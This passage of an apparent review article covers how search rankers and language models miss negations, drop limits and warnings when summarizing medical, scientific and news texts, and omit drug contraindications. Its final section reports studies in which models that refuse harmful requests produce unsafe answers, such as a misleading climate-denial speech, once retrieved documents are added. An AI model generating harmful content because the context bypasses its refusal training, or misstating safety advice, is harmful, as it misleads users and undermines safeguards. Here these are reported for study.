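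Late interaction falls between the two. ColBERT, the late-interaction ranker in both studies, keeps an embedding for each piece of a word in the document. It matches each piece of the question to the closest piece of the document and adds up the similarity scores. A word like "not" is rarely the closest match for anything in a question, so it usually adds nothing to the total. In every example Weller and colleagues inspected, the first version of ColBERT ignored the negation words.

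Joint processing is slow because the program has to run again for each pair of question and document, so search systems reserve it for re-ranking. In a RAG system built this way, the re-ranker is the first component with a fair chance of detecting a negation.

Newer embedding models still seem to have this weakness. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite documents so that one claim was reversed and the rest stayed the same. For example, a child's white blood cell count that "will return to normal" in the original "often remains elevated" in the rewrite. The study then searched for the topic and compared the scores of the two versions in about 63,000 pairs, excluding those that a retriever did not find. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56.0% of pairs and a recent Jina model did so in 52.2%, where 50% would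 mean no preference.

BM25, a word-counting method from the 1990s, scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, and in 83.9% of those with the smallest edits. BM25 does not represent meaning, so the edits probably removed words that the original shared with the query. A retriever can also be right to rate both versions as equally relevant, because the queries, unlike NevIR's questions, were not aimed at one version in particular. The test does show that the newer models' scores hardly reflect a contradiction, so a later component has to detect it. Some edited documents also still supported the original claim. Two people checked a sample of 120 and judged that the edit had removed that support in 88% and 58% of cases.

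Weller and colleagues introduce their test, NevIR, with a screenshot of the seizure snippet, which they attribute to a failure to catch the negation. NevIR can't confirm that explanation because its negations are inside the paragraph, close to the claim they change, and no paragraph depends on a heading that an extractor has removed. If Google's extractor had already separated the "do not" from the list, even a ranker with a perfect score would have received only four ordinary instructions.

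The two faults can combine when a ranker that gives little weight to negation rates a list of things to avoid as highly as a list of things to do, and an extractor then copies the list without its heading. Weller and colleagues add that the Utah hospital has since rewritten its page, which contained no negation words when they looked. They wonder whether writers and searchers have both learned from poor results to avoid negation, which would also explain why people rarely type "not" into a search engine.

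### Training rankers on negation

The data that developers commonly use to train rankers contain little negation, so an obvious remedy is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples. Weller and colleagues did this with 948 of their pairs, and van den Elsen and colleagues repeated it. A bi-encoder rose from 11.1% to about 50% on pairs it had not seen, and ColBERT also reached about 50%. MonoT5-base, a medium-sized cross-encoder, rose from 34.9% to more than 70%. Mistral 7B, a language model, rose from 46.3% to about the same level as MonoT5.

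The improvement came with worse performance on ordinary searches. The researchers measured this by mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, a large collection of real web queries. A query scores 1 if the first relevant result is at the top, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on, or 0 if the top ten contain nothing relevant. The final score is the average over all queries.

| Model | Point at which training stopped | NevIR | Ordinary search |
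|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder (multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1) | Best NevIR score | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| Bi-encoder (multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1) | Best average of both scores | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| Cross-encoder (MonoT5-base) | Best NevIR score | 71.3% | 0.16 |
| Cross-encoder (MonoT5-base) | Best average of both scores | 71.6% | 0.30 |

With a score of 0.06, the bi-encoder was almost useless as a search engine. When a query named a well-known person, it now ranked documents about other famous people above documents about that person. Stopping training at a better point avoided much of the damage and barely lowered the NevIR score. Mistral's ordinary ranking performance seemed to stay stable throughout, but the researchers could test it on only 87 queries.

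*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. An embedding model trained on negation scored 40.6% on NevIR, compared with 8.1% for an ordinary one. On a set of general retrieval tests, it scored 35.8 and the ordinary model scored 43.1.

The fine-tuned rankers also may not have learned much about negation in general. Van den Elsen and colleagues tested them on ExcluIR, a collection of 3,452 queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Each query comes with two documents, and the ranker has to put the right one first, so guessing scores 50%. Training on either NevIR or ExcluIR alone improved only MonoT5 on the other collection; the bi-encoder, ColBERT and Mistral did not improve. Training on both gave every model its best score on each collection, or close to it.

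The transfer is weak partly because NevIR's decisive negation is in the document, while ExcluIR's is in the query. Another reason is that negation takes many forms. Petcu and colleagues distinguish words like "not" and "none", exclusions like "besides", prefixes and suffixes like "un-" and "-less", inherently negative verbs like "avoid" and "refuse", and pairs of opposites. A model that handles one form may not recognize another. This matters for warnings because web pages express them in nearly all of these ways, and phrases like "what to avoid" and "common mistakes" don't contain the word "not".

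Another approach corrects the ranker's scores without changing the ranker. *E-SENS* (2026) splits a query into the part the user wants and the part they exclude, scores each document against both, and lowers the rank of documents that match the excluded part. This takes extra computation and depends on splitting the query correctly. The penalty also applies to the whole document, so for a query that excludes tulips, a good page about Dutch flowers could rank lower because it mentions them once.

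Hospital computer systems have dealt with a narrower version of the problem for decades. Clinical notes often record that a patient does *not* have a condition, and a search for that condition should skip those notes. Programs such as NegEx, from 2001, use rules to find negative words and identify the medical terms they apply to. According to van den Elsen and colleagues, these programs reduce false matches considerably, but they do less well beyond simple phrases and need adjusting for each medical field.

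### Asking for anything but the answer

A language model that misses a negation can do more damage than a ranker that places a misleading document too high, because the user reads the answer the model writes. Several studies from 2026 test language models with a negation in the prompt. None tests a model answering from a web page with a negative heading, so they provide only indirect evidence about answer extraction.

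In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six existing tests, including some about pictures and some that require logical reasoning, and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which almost any city other than Madrid is a correct answer. For the original questions that a model had answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version.

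| Model | Same answer despite the negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

These rates are high for a test that only requires the model to name something else. But people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. The rates therefore don't predict how often a model would misread a sensible warning.

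The more confident a model was of the answer it had to avoid, such as "Madrid", the more likely it was to repeat it. One would expect the opposite from a person, since knowing the answer makes it easier to avoid. Models also often gave the same replacements, such as "Paris" for capitals. When the answer they had to avoid was one of these common replacements, they repeated it much more often.

Some of the same models do far better on other tasks. *Not What You Meant* (2026) uses logic puzzles in which statements can deny one another in a loop, so the solution depends on the exact rule for interpreting "not". When the prompt stated the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every puzzle, and their written reasoning applied the rule correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 can therefore handle difficult negation when the prompt draws attention to it, and still repeat "Madrid" when it doesn't. A warning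 on a web page is more like the second case, because the user's question usually doesn't draw attention to negation. None of these studies includes the stronger models released since.

Telling a model to watch out for negation has helped, though not by much overall. Barreto and Jana, in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tried prompts that warned about negation or gave the model a role to play. Accuracy rose by up to 3.17% overall, but by up to 25.14% on questions where a negation was a distraction. Solved examples can also help if the model is good enough to learn from them. In the reproduction of NevIR, five examples raised GPT-4o's score from 70.1% to 76.9% but lowered Mistral 7B's from 46.3% to 39.0%.

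### Negations that register inside a model but not in its answer

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to process the "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined the internals of six models with publicly available weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the scores for a right and a wrong next word. The right word scored higher in 92% to 97% of cases without a negation, but in only 45% to 58% of cases with one. The mistakes included "bird".

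The researchers also checked whether the negation moved the scores in the right direction. Suppose a model scores "bird" five points above "dog" after "can fly", but only one point above it after "cannot fly". The model still answers "bird", but the negation has had an effect. By this measure, the six models responded to the negation in 95% to 98% of cases. The measure is lenient because it counts any shift in the right direction, however small.

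Language models process text in a series of layers, and components called attention heads carry information from one word to another. Zhou and colleagues found stronger evidence by blocking the attention heads in the later layers. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%, so the models still got about a third of them wrong. They conclude that the earlier layers work out the negation and that some later heads override it with familiar associations, such as the one between flying and birds. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because they report the best result over all the layers they tried.

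Zhou and colleagues traced in more detail how Llama and Mistral process negation. In the first few layers, information about "not" moves to the word it applies to. Attention heads in the middle layers then pass something like the opposite concept to the end of the sentence. After "not a gas", for example, they raise the score of "solid". The researchers found signs of this in more than 80% of their examples. In more than 30%, they also found signs that the model was suppressing the negated concept.

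Yoon and colleagues describe a somewhat different process, mostly in Gemma 3 12B, in which the negation weakens the attention heads that would retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens other components that favor "Paris". The model never uses "Madrid" to decide what to rule out. Both accounts may be right, because the tasks differ. "Not a gas" names the thing to exclude, but "not the capital of Spain" requires the model to recall "Madrid" first, which makes the model more likely to give it as the answer.

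Yoon and colleagues found the same changes in failed cases as in successful ones, but weaker. One attention head normally gave 36% of its attention to words like "Spain". After a negation, this fell to 9% when the model answered correctly, but only to 17% when it repeated its original answer. The researchers therefore trained Gemma 3 12B to make a larger correction the more confident it was of the original answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on the five other tests. The model's general ability hardly declined. Ordinary fine-tuning changed about as many answers, but the model had mostly learned to give the same few replacements every time.

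If these findings carry over to longer texts, a chatbot could receive a warning, partly process it, and still ignore it. Checking whether the warning was in the prompt would not be enough to explain why the answer reversed it.

### Judgments that change when "should" becomes "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) used 14 moral dilemmas to test whether 16 language models respond consistently to "should" and "should not". In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from a permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with the statement that he should rob it and, in a separate prompt, with the statement that he should not. Agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" both counted as endorsing the robbery, so a consistent model would endorse it at the same rate in both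 versions.

A more complicated version of the statement, "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", changes more than the negation, so its results don't measure the effect of negation alone.

| Models | "Should" | "Should not" | "Should not ... if it means" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (LLaMA 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B, Phi-4-mini) | 24% | 77% | 100% |
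| Eight US commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 34% | 57% |
| Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 | 37% | 21% | 44% |

The small models in the first row mostly answered "disagree" to both kinds of statement, and the "not" had almost no effect on their answers. Their endorsement rate of 24% for "should" means that they disagreed with 76% of those statements. Their rate of 77% for "should not" means that they disagreed with 77% of those, because disagreeing with a "should not" statement counts as endorsing the action. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that prohibiting an action made the models favor it.

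Elkins and Chun also had two people read 198 of the responses in full. The scoring had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but 39 were not, and 25 of those 39 argued against the action. In 13% of all the responses, the reasoning contradicted the model's own verdict. This may be partly because the models had to give the verdict before explaining it. When the researchers used this human coding to adjust the results, genuine support across all the models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not".

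Some papers repeat the figures without this correction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gives 77% and 100% as the rates at which open models endorse prohibited actions. In its own experiments, models' accuracy on the same content varied widely depending on whether the negation used "not" or a prefix such as "un-".

Larger models were also affected. In the robbery case, endorsement by the US commercial models rose from 40% to 98%, although these rates come from the automatic scoring and are probably too high. Reasoning seemed to help. Across the study's four wordings, Grok 4.1's endorsement rate varied by 47 percentage points without reasoning and by 20 points with it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash varied least, by 18 points each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 varied by 71.

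Elkins and Chun caution that they tested opinions about dilemmas with no agreed answer, not whether models obey instructions. First-aid questions are different because they usually have a clear right answer, which probably appears many times in a model's training data. Medical dilemmas did produce smaller swings than financial ones, but the study had only two of each.

### Warnings in training data

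Models can also learn a warned-against action during training. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on insecure program code. The model wrote insecure code in 16.7% of its answers before this training, in 83.3% after training on code without warnings, and in 76.7% after training on code with labels such as "DO NOT USE". Every answer from the model trained with warnings also reproduced the label, so it had learned to write the label and the bad code together. Training on written descriptions of the flaws, without any code, raised the rate only to 33.3%. The study has a single author and tested one kind of content on models of at most 3 billion parameters. Its percentages all fit a sample of just 30 answers per condition, which could be too small to detect a moderate benefit from the warnings. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed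 that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model can absorb false claims from training documents, but those documents presented the claims as true. It remains open whether a large model trained on thousands of pages warning against a first-aid mistake would be more likely to recommend it.

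## Medical, scientific and news summaries that drop limits and cautions

When a chatbot summarizes an article that someone has pasted in and leaves out a limit the article states, a search step can't have caused the omission, because the model had the whole text.

### How shortening removes a limit

Every summary must leave things out, and limits are among the easiest to cut. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, quote the conclusion of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The first row below paraphrases that conclusion, and each later row shortens it.

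| Version | Words | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Over 26 weeks, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index. | 30 | |
| Over 26 weeks, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. | 18 | The weekly dose and the lack of effect on body mass index |
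| Dulaglutide controls blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. | 11 | The length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo |
| Dulaglutide controls diabetes. | 3 | The age of the patients and the type of diabetes |

All four versions are complete sentences. A sentence reads just as well without a qualifier like "over 26 weeks", so a writer who is short of space tends to cut it. Cutting it also makes room for another finding, and people who have only the summary can't tell that it is gone.

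The 18-word version still follows from the original, but the 11-word version doesn't, because it presents the outcome of one trial as a lasting property of the drug. A reader with type 1 diabetes could think the result in the last version applies to them.

Short summaries are more likely to drop limits, but they don't have to. For example, the 14-word sentence "In young people with type 2 diabetes, dulaglutide beat a placebo for 26 weeks" keeps the main ones. A summary from Meta's model Llama 3.3 instead described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes. It names the right patients but omits the 26 weeks and the placebo. It also adds "safe", although the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote covers only effectiveness.

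### Trial results restated as general facts

Peters and Chin-Yee studied how often models broaden a result in this way. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and several versions of Claude and Llama. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles, all from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as generalized if any of its results took one of three forms. A generic is a claim about a whole category without a number or a word like "many", as in "parental warmth is protective". A result in the present tense applies beyond the people who took part in the study, whereas the past tense limits it to them. An action-guiding result is a recommendation about what to do. They compared each summary with its original and did not check whether the broader claim was true.

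Six models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts twice, once with a plain request and once with a prompt that included "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Text | Generalized after a plain request | Generalized after a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
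| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They did not test this explanation, and they tried only one wording, so a different request might work. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

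Some published comparisons sound larger than they are because they use odds. Llama 3.3 generalized in 89% of its summaries, compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times the share. The paper describes the summaries as 39 times more likely to generalize because it compares odds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized in 40% of its summaries, twice the share of the abstracts. The paper recommends Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but a larger sample might have made that difference significant.

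Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarize new research for physicians. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so they might have done worse than these specialists.

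It is less clear how much harm the broader claims could do. Generics and recommendations are usually in the present tense too, so the three forms overlap. In every condition in the detailed figures, which cover four older models, the number of newly generalized summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. The headline rates are therefore close to a count of tense changes, some of which are harmless. In one example, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, but still limited the claim to adults with obesity.

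More serious changes were less common. After a plain request for a summary, the older models turned a limited result into a generic claim in 6.5% to 26.5% of their summaries. They turned a description into a recommendation in at most 5%. Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, so the study covers none of the current models.

### Omissions and inventions in clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use language models to turn recorded consultations into notes for patients' files. A detail missing from a note can directly affect treatment, and researchers have counted omissions separately from invented details.

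In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 mock consultations, using 18 setups. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

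| | Unsupported content in the note | Content omitted from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 note sentences | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Share that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Number that were major | 84 | 286 |

Across all the notes, there were more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions. A larger share of the inventions were major, however, and Asgari and colleagues conclude from this that inventions are more likely to cause harm, which is true of a single error.

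The two rates are also not directly comparable, because one is a share of the note and the other a share of the conversation. The doctors counted a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant, but the 3.45% is a share of all sentences in the conversation, including greetings and repetition that don't belong in a medical file. The share of relevant sentences that went missing must therefore be higher than 3.45%.

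Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 56 contradicted something said in the consultation. The researchers call these negations and count them as hallucinations, although they are closer to reversals than to fabrications. Most appeared in the plan, the part of the note that sets out next steps for colleagues and patients.

Changing the prompt helped considerably. In one version, the researchers told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate, and it made 24 major omissions in 25 notes. In a later version, they dropped that sentence and told the model to include all important negations, such as the absence of a fever, and to write "unknown" where the status of a problem was unclear. Major omissions fell to 10, and major inventions fell from 4 to 1. GPT-4 kept more of the cautions even though both prompts called for extremely concise notes. The researchers changed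 the template at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to any single instruction.

In another setup, GPT-4 broke the transcript into separate facts before writing the note. Major omissions rose to 47 and major inventions to 25, possibly because each fact lost its connection to the rest of the conversation, as a chunk does in a RAG system.

Human note-takers leave things out too. An earlier study cited by Asgari and colleagues found that their notes averaged one error and four omissions. GPT-4 averaged 3.8 omissions, but the two studies may have counted differently. The hallucination rate may also be unusually low. Published rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries.

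The gap between omissions and hallucinations was even wider with a later model. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week trial at a Stanford hospital, where a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' stays. Physicians reviewed 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25% and hallucinations in 2%. The system added citations to reduce hallucinations, but readers can't use citations to spot what a summary left out.

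Some of the Stanford drafts did not show that the doctors were unsure of a diagnosis or were considering several. The physicians rated 88% of the drafts as having no potential for harm, and the omissions did not change any immediate decisions. But they were reviewing summaries of patients in their own unit. A family doctor who received such a summary later would have been less likely to notice that a diagnosis presented as firm had originally been uncertain.

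### Summaries as good as a specialist's

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study of radiology reports and clinical records in which model summaries were comparable to those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%.

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, summarizing the research on a clinical question. Ten specialists each wrote a short answer to one question about headaches. Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The specialists then rated answers to questions they had not written about, without knowing who or what had written each one.

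| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Sonnet did not differ significantly from the specialists on any of the four scores. It lost fewer points for fabricated content and excessive length, while the specialists lost fewer for misinterpreting research and leaving out important concepts. The raters preferred the specialists' answers in 26 of 50 comparisons. With only 50 ratings for each kind of answer, the study could easily have missed a real difference in completeness or usefulness.

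The models had to search for research first, so a concept missing from an answer may also have been missing from the search results. The raters graded the answers against their own knowledge and didn't check whether the answers kept each limit in the cited abstracts, so Sonnet's high score for correctness doesn't rule out the broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee measured.

### News summaries and the advice on vaping

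Some news summaries involve no search either. Apple's phones used to condense news alerts into about a line. According to Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*, Apple shelved the feature after a summary made it look as if the BBC had reported that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murder, had shot himself. He had not, so the error was more than an omitted qualification.

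In December 2024 the BBC put questions about the news to four assistants that can search the web (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity), and its journalists reviewed the answers. Nieman Lab reports that 51% of the answers had significant problems of some kind. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or absent from the article.

Britain's health service, the NHS, recommends vaping to smokers who want to quit, as Press Gazette notes. But Gemini stated that the NHS was against taking up vaping and told smokers trying to quit to "use other methods". This is the reverse of the error in the seizure snippet, which turned a warning into a recommendation. A smoker who believed Gemini's answer might give up on a method that could have helped.

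The cause is uncertain. Advice not to start vaping makes sense for people who don't smoke, and Gemini may have dropped that limit and applied the advice to smokers. It may also have made up the second half of the sentence.

The Inquirer's article about the test, *AI chatbots can’t summarize news accurately, says BBC study*, quoted Gemini's mistake but then got the correction wrong, stating that the NHS does not recommend vaping as a way to quit smoking. A search engine that extracted this sentence would repeat the error with a news site as its source.

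The BBC repeated the test on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of the same four assistants gave in May and June 2025, and found significant problems in 45%. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included claims that the cited page did not support. Among the answers the BBC judged, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

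The EBU's context category is the closest measure of lost framing, and 14% of answers had a significant problem with context. Journalists reported a problem when an answer lacked information or viewpoints that a non-expert would need to avoid being misled. They did not record whether the missing material was in the source, so the figure includes answers that faithfully summarized an article that lacked it too.

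One of the EBU's examples does show an answer omitting its source's framing. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a comedy segment as evidence. The source was a joke, like the Onion article about eating rocks that Google's AI Overviews used. Gemini also altered a quotation from the segment and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

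### Drug warnings that only the label contains

A summary can be faithful to its source and still lack a vital caution, because the source never contained it. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, looked for this problem in texts about medicines. They compared a drug's indications (the conditions it treats) with its contraindications (the conditions that make it dangerous to take).

For each drug, they took three indications and three contraindications from a medical database, then searched for them in the drug's Wikipedia article, up to 40 PubMed abstracts and the label that US regulators require. The table covers the 472 drugs for which they found a label.

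| Source | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 22% | 11% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts | 31% | 17% |
| The label's section on that subject | 19% | 3% |
| The whole label | 24% | 23% |

Articles and abstracts thus cover a drug's benefits more than its contraindications, while the whole label covers both about equally. Only the label links the antifungal drug ketoconazole to torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, or the antidepressant desvenlafaxine to a sudden form of glaucoma. Still, the label named just 11.4% of the contraindications that the other sources lacked. The rates are low partly because the database is very specific. For instance, it lists "adult-onset myasthenia gravis" where a label warns about myasthenia gravis in general, and the researchers did not count that as a match.

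The database also uses "contraindication" loosely. Four people read a sample of the matching sentences and classed more than 80% as warnings about risks or side effects and about 10% as outright prohibitions. That helps explain why the label's contraindications section contained so few of these sentences. A program that retrieved only that section would miss most of the warnings.

Rayeed and colleagues then gave multiple-choice questions to small language models. When Qwen2.5 models were given no document, their accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% to 49.8% as model size grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%, compared with 20% for guessing.

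The models could use a warning when they were given one. In a harder test, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters received a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed. When the passage included the right condition, their accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications. The researchers also tried a passage from the label instead.

| Contraindication questions | Correct with Wikipedia and PubMed | Correct with the label |
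|---|---|---|
| Label names the condition (135 questions) | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| Label does not name it (211 questions) | 17.1% | 12.2% |

The label helped only when it contained the answer. The gain across all the contraindication questions was 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. A system that answers drug safety questions should therefore consult the label, check whether it covers the patient's condition, and decline to answer if it doesn't.

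Larger models have trouble with contraindications as well. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) collected 791 mistakes about contraindications that models had made in simulated consultations. They turned each into a new question, and GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake in 524 cases. Every question started from a known mistake, and the researchers could make it harder if both models passed, so this is not an ordinary error rate. The result also doesn't show whether the models lacked the fact or failed to apply it.

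Even a drug label can lose its warnings when a program cuts it up. Many of the warnings are bare items in a list, such as "Kidney or liver problems" on the label of the stomach drug rabeprazole. Most of the people who read that line took it for a warning because it came from a section of warnings. Labels also list approved uses as fragments without a verb, so the name of a disease without its heading could mean that the drug treats the disease or causes it.

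## Retrieval safety tests: harmful answers drawn from harmless documents

Most of the answers described so far were responses to innocent questions. Safety researchers study users who ask a chatbot for something harmful, such as help committing fraud or writing propaganda. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, but a model that would otherwise refuse may comply when a RAG system gives it documents on the subject, even if those documents are harmless or argue against what the user wants.

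### Harmful questions with Wikipedia passages attached

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. The questions came from nine existing test sets and covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware and physical harm to misinformation and unlicensed legal advice. They split English Wikipedia into about 20.5 million passages of at least 1,000 characters, then used BM25, a word-counting method, to retrieve the five passages that best matched each question.

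Each model answered every question in three settings: with no documents, with the five passages and an instruction to use nothing else, and with the passages and permission to use its own knowledge too. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, read each question and answer without the passages and labeled the answer safe or unsafe. Its labels agreed with those of another automatic judge 85% of the time.

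Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with documents than without. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Results were nearly the same whether or not a model could add its own knowledge, so the figures below are from the documents-only setting. They show how often six of the models answered unsafely with and without a harmful passage among the five provided.

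| Model | No documents | Five harmless passages | At least one harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers stayed low, at about 1%, when it had documents. Zephyr gave so many unsafe answers without documents that adding harmless passages made little difference. Gemma's low rate is misleading because the model was bad at using documents. On ordinary questions whose answers were in the passages, it got 42.5% right and refused to answer 22.2%, while every other model got more than 63% right and refused fewer than 5%.

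### Where Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from

An and colleagues called a set of five passages unsafe if at least one contained a harmful answer to the question. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, and most of those were about malware. Llama-3-8B's results per 1,000 questions are as follows.

| Passages | Questions | Rate of unsafe answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set | 947 | 7.9% | 74.8 |
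| Unsafe set | 53 | 31.5% | 16.7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9.2% | 91.5 |

Safe sets therefore account for 74.8 of the 91.5 unsafe answers, or about 82% (the paper gives 81.8%). An unsafe set was four times as likely as a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer, but unsafe sets were rare. If the researchers had removed every harmful passage from Wikipedia, and the affected questions had then produced unsafe answers at the same rate as the rest, the overall rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

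This calculation depends on the labels. An and colleagues counted a passage as harmful only if two models labeled it harmful, and then checked the flagged passages by hand for false alarms. Some harmful passages could therefore have remained in the "safe" sets, but mislabeling is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If truly safe sets led to unsafe answers 0.3% of the time, the same rate as with no documents, and mislabeled sets did so 31.5% of the time, about a quarter of the "safe" sets would have to be mislabeled to produce a rate of 7.9%.

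### A text about climate denial becomes a speech for it

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages and offered two explanations, but they didn't report how many answers fit each one.

A model can use a document against its purpose. In an example from An and colleagues, a user requested a misleading political speech, and Llama-3-8B refused when it had no documents. When the search supplied passages about climate change, the model wrote a speech claiming that the threat was greatly exaggerated. One passage summarized a book that treats climate denial as a disease of society, and another explained how to make the problem feel less remote to the public. An and colleagues suggest that the model took the reasons the passages gave for people's denial and presented them as evidence.

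Another of the five passages makes the example less clear-cut. It reported that a French television weather presenter had accused leading climatologists of misleading the world. Wikipedia attributed the accusation to him, so labeling the passage safe was reasonable. But a model that ignored the attribution could have repeated the accusation as fact, much as Google did with the recipe Scocca had quoted.

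The other explanation is that the documents lead the model to reveal knowledge it already has. Many points in the speech were in none of the passages, although the researchers had told the model to use nothing else. When they gave Llama-3-8B ordinary questions with random passages, it answered only 0.3% correctly, so it rarely broke that instruction by falling back on what it had learned in training.

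An and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause, because it mostly uses questions without documents. A request to summarize sources doesn't resemble those questions, so the model may treat the subject as acceptable and then use everything it learned in training to give a helpful answer. They did not test this idea.

### Documents that contain the answer and documents that don't

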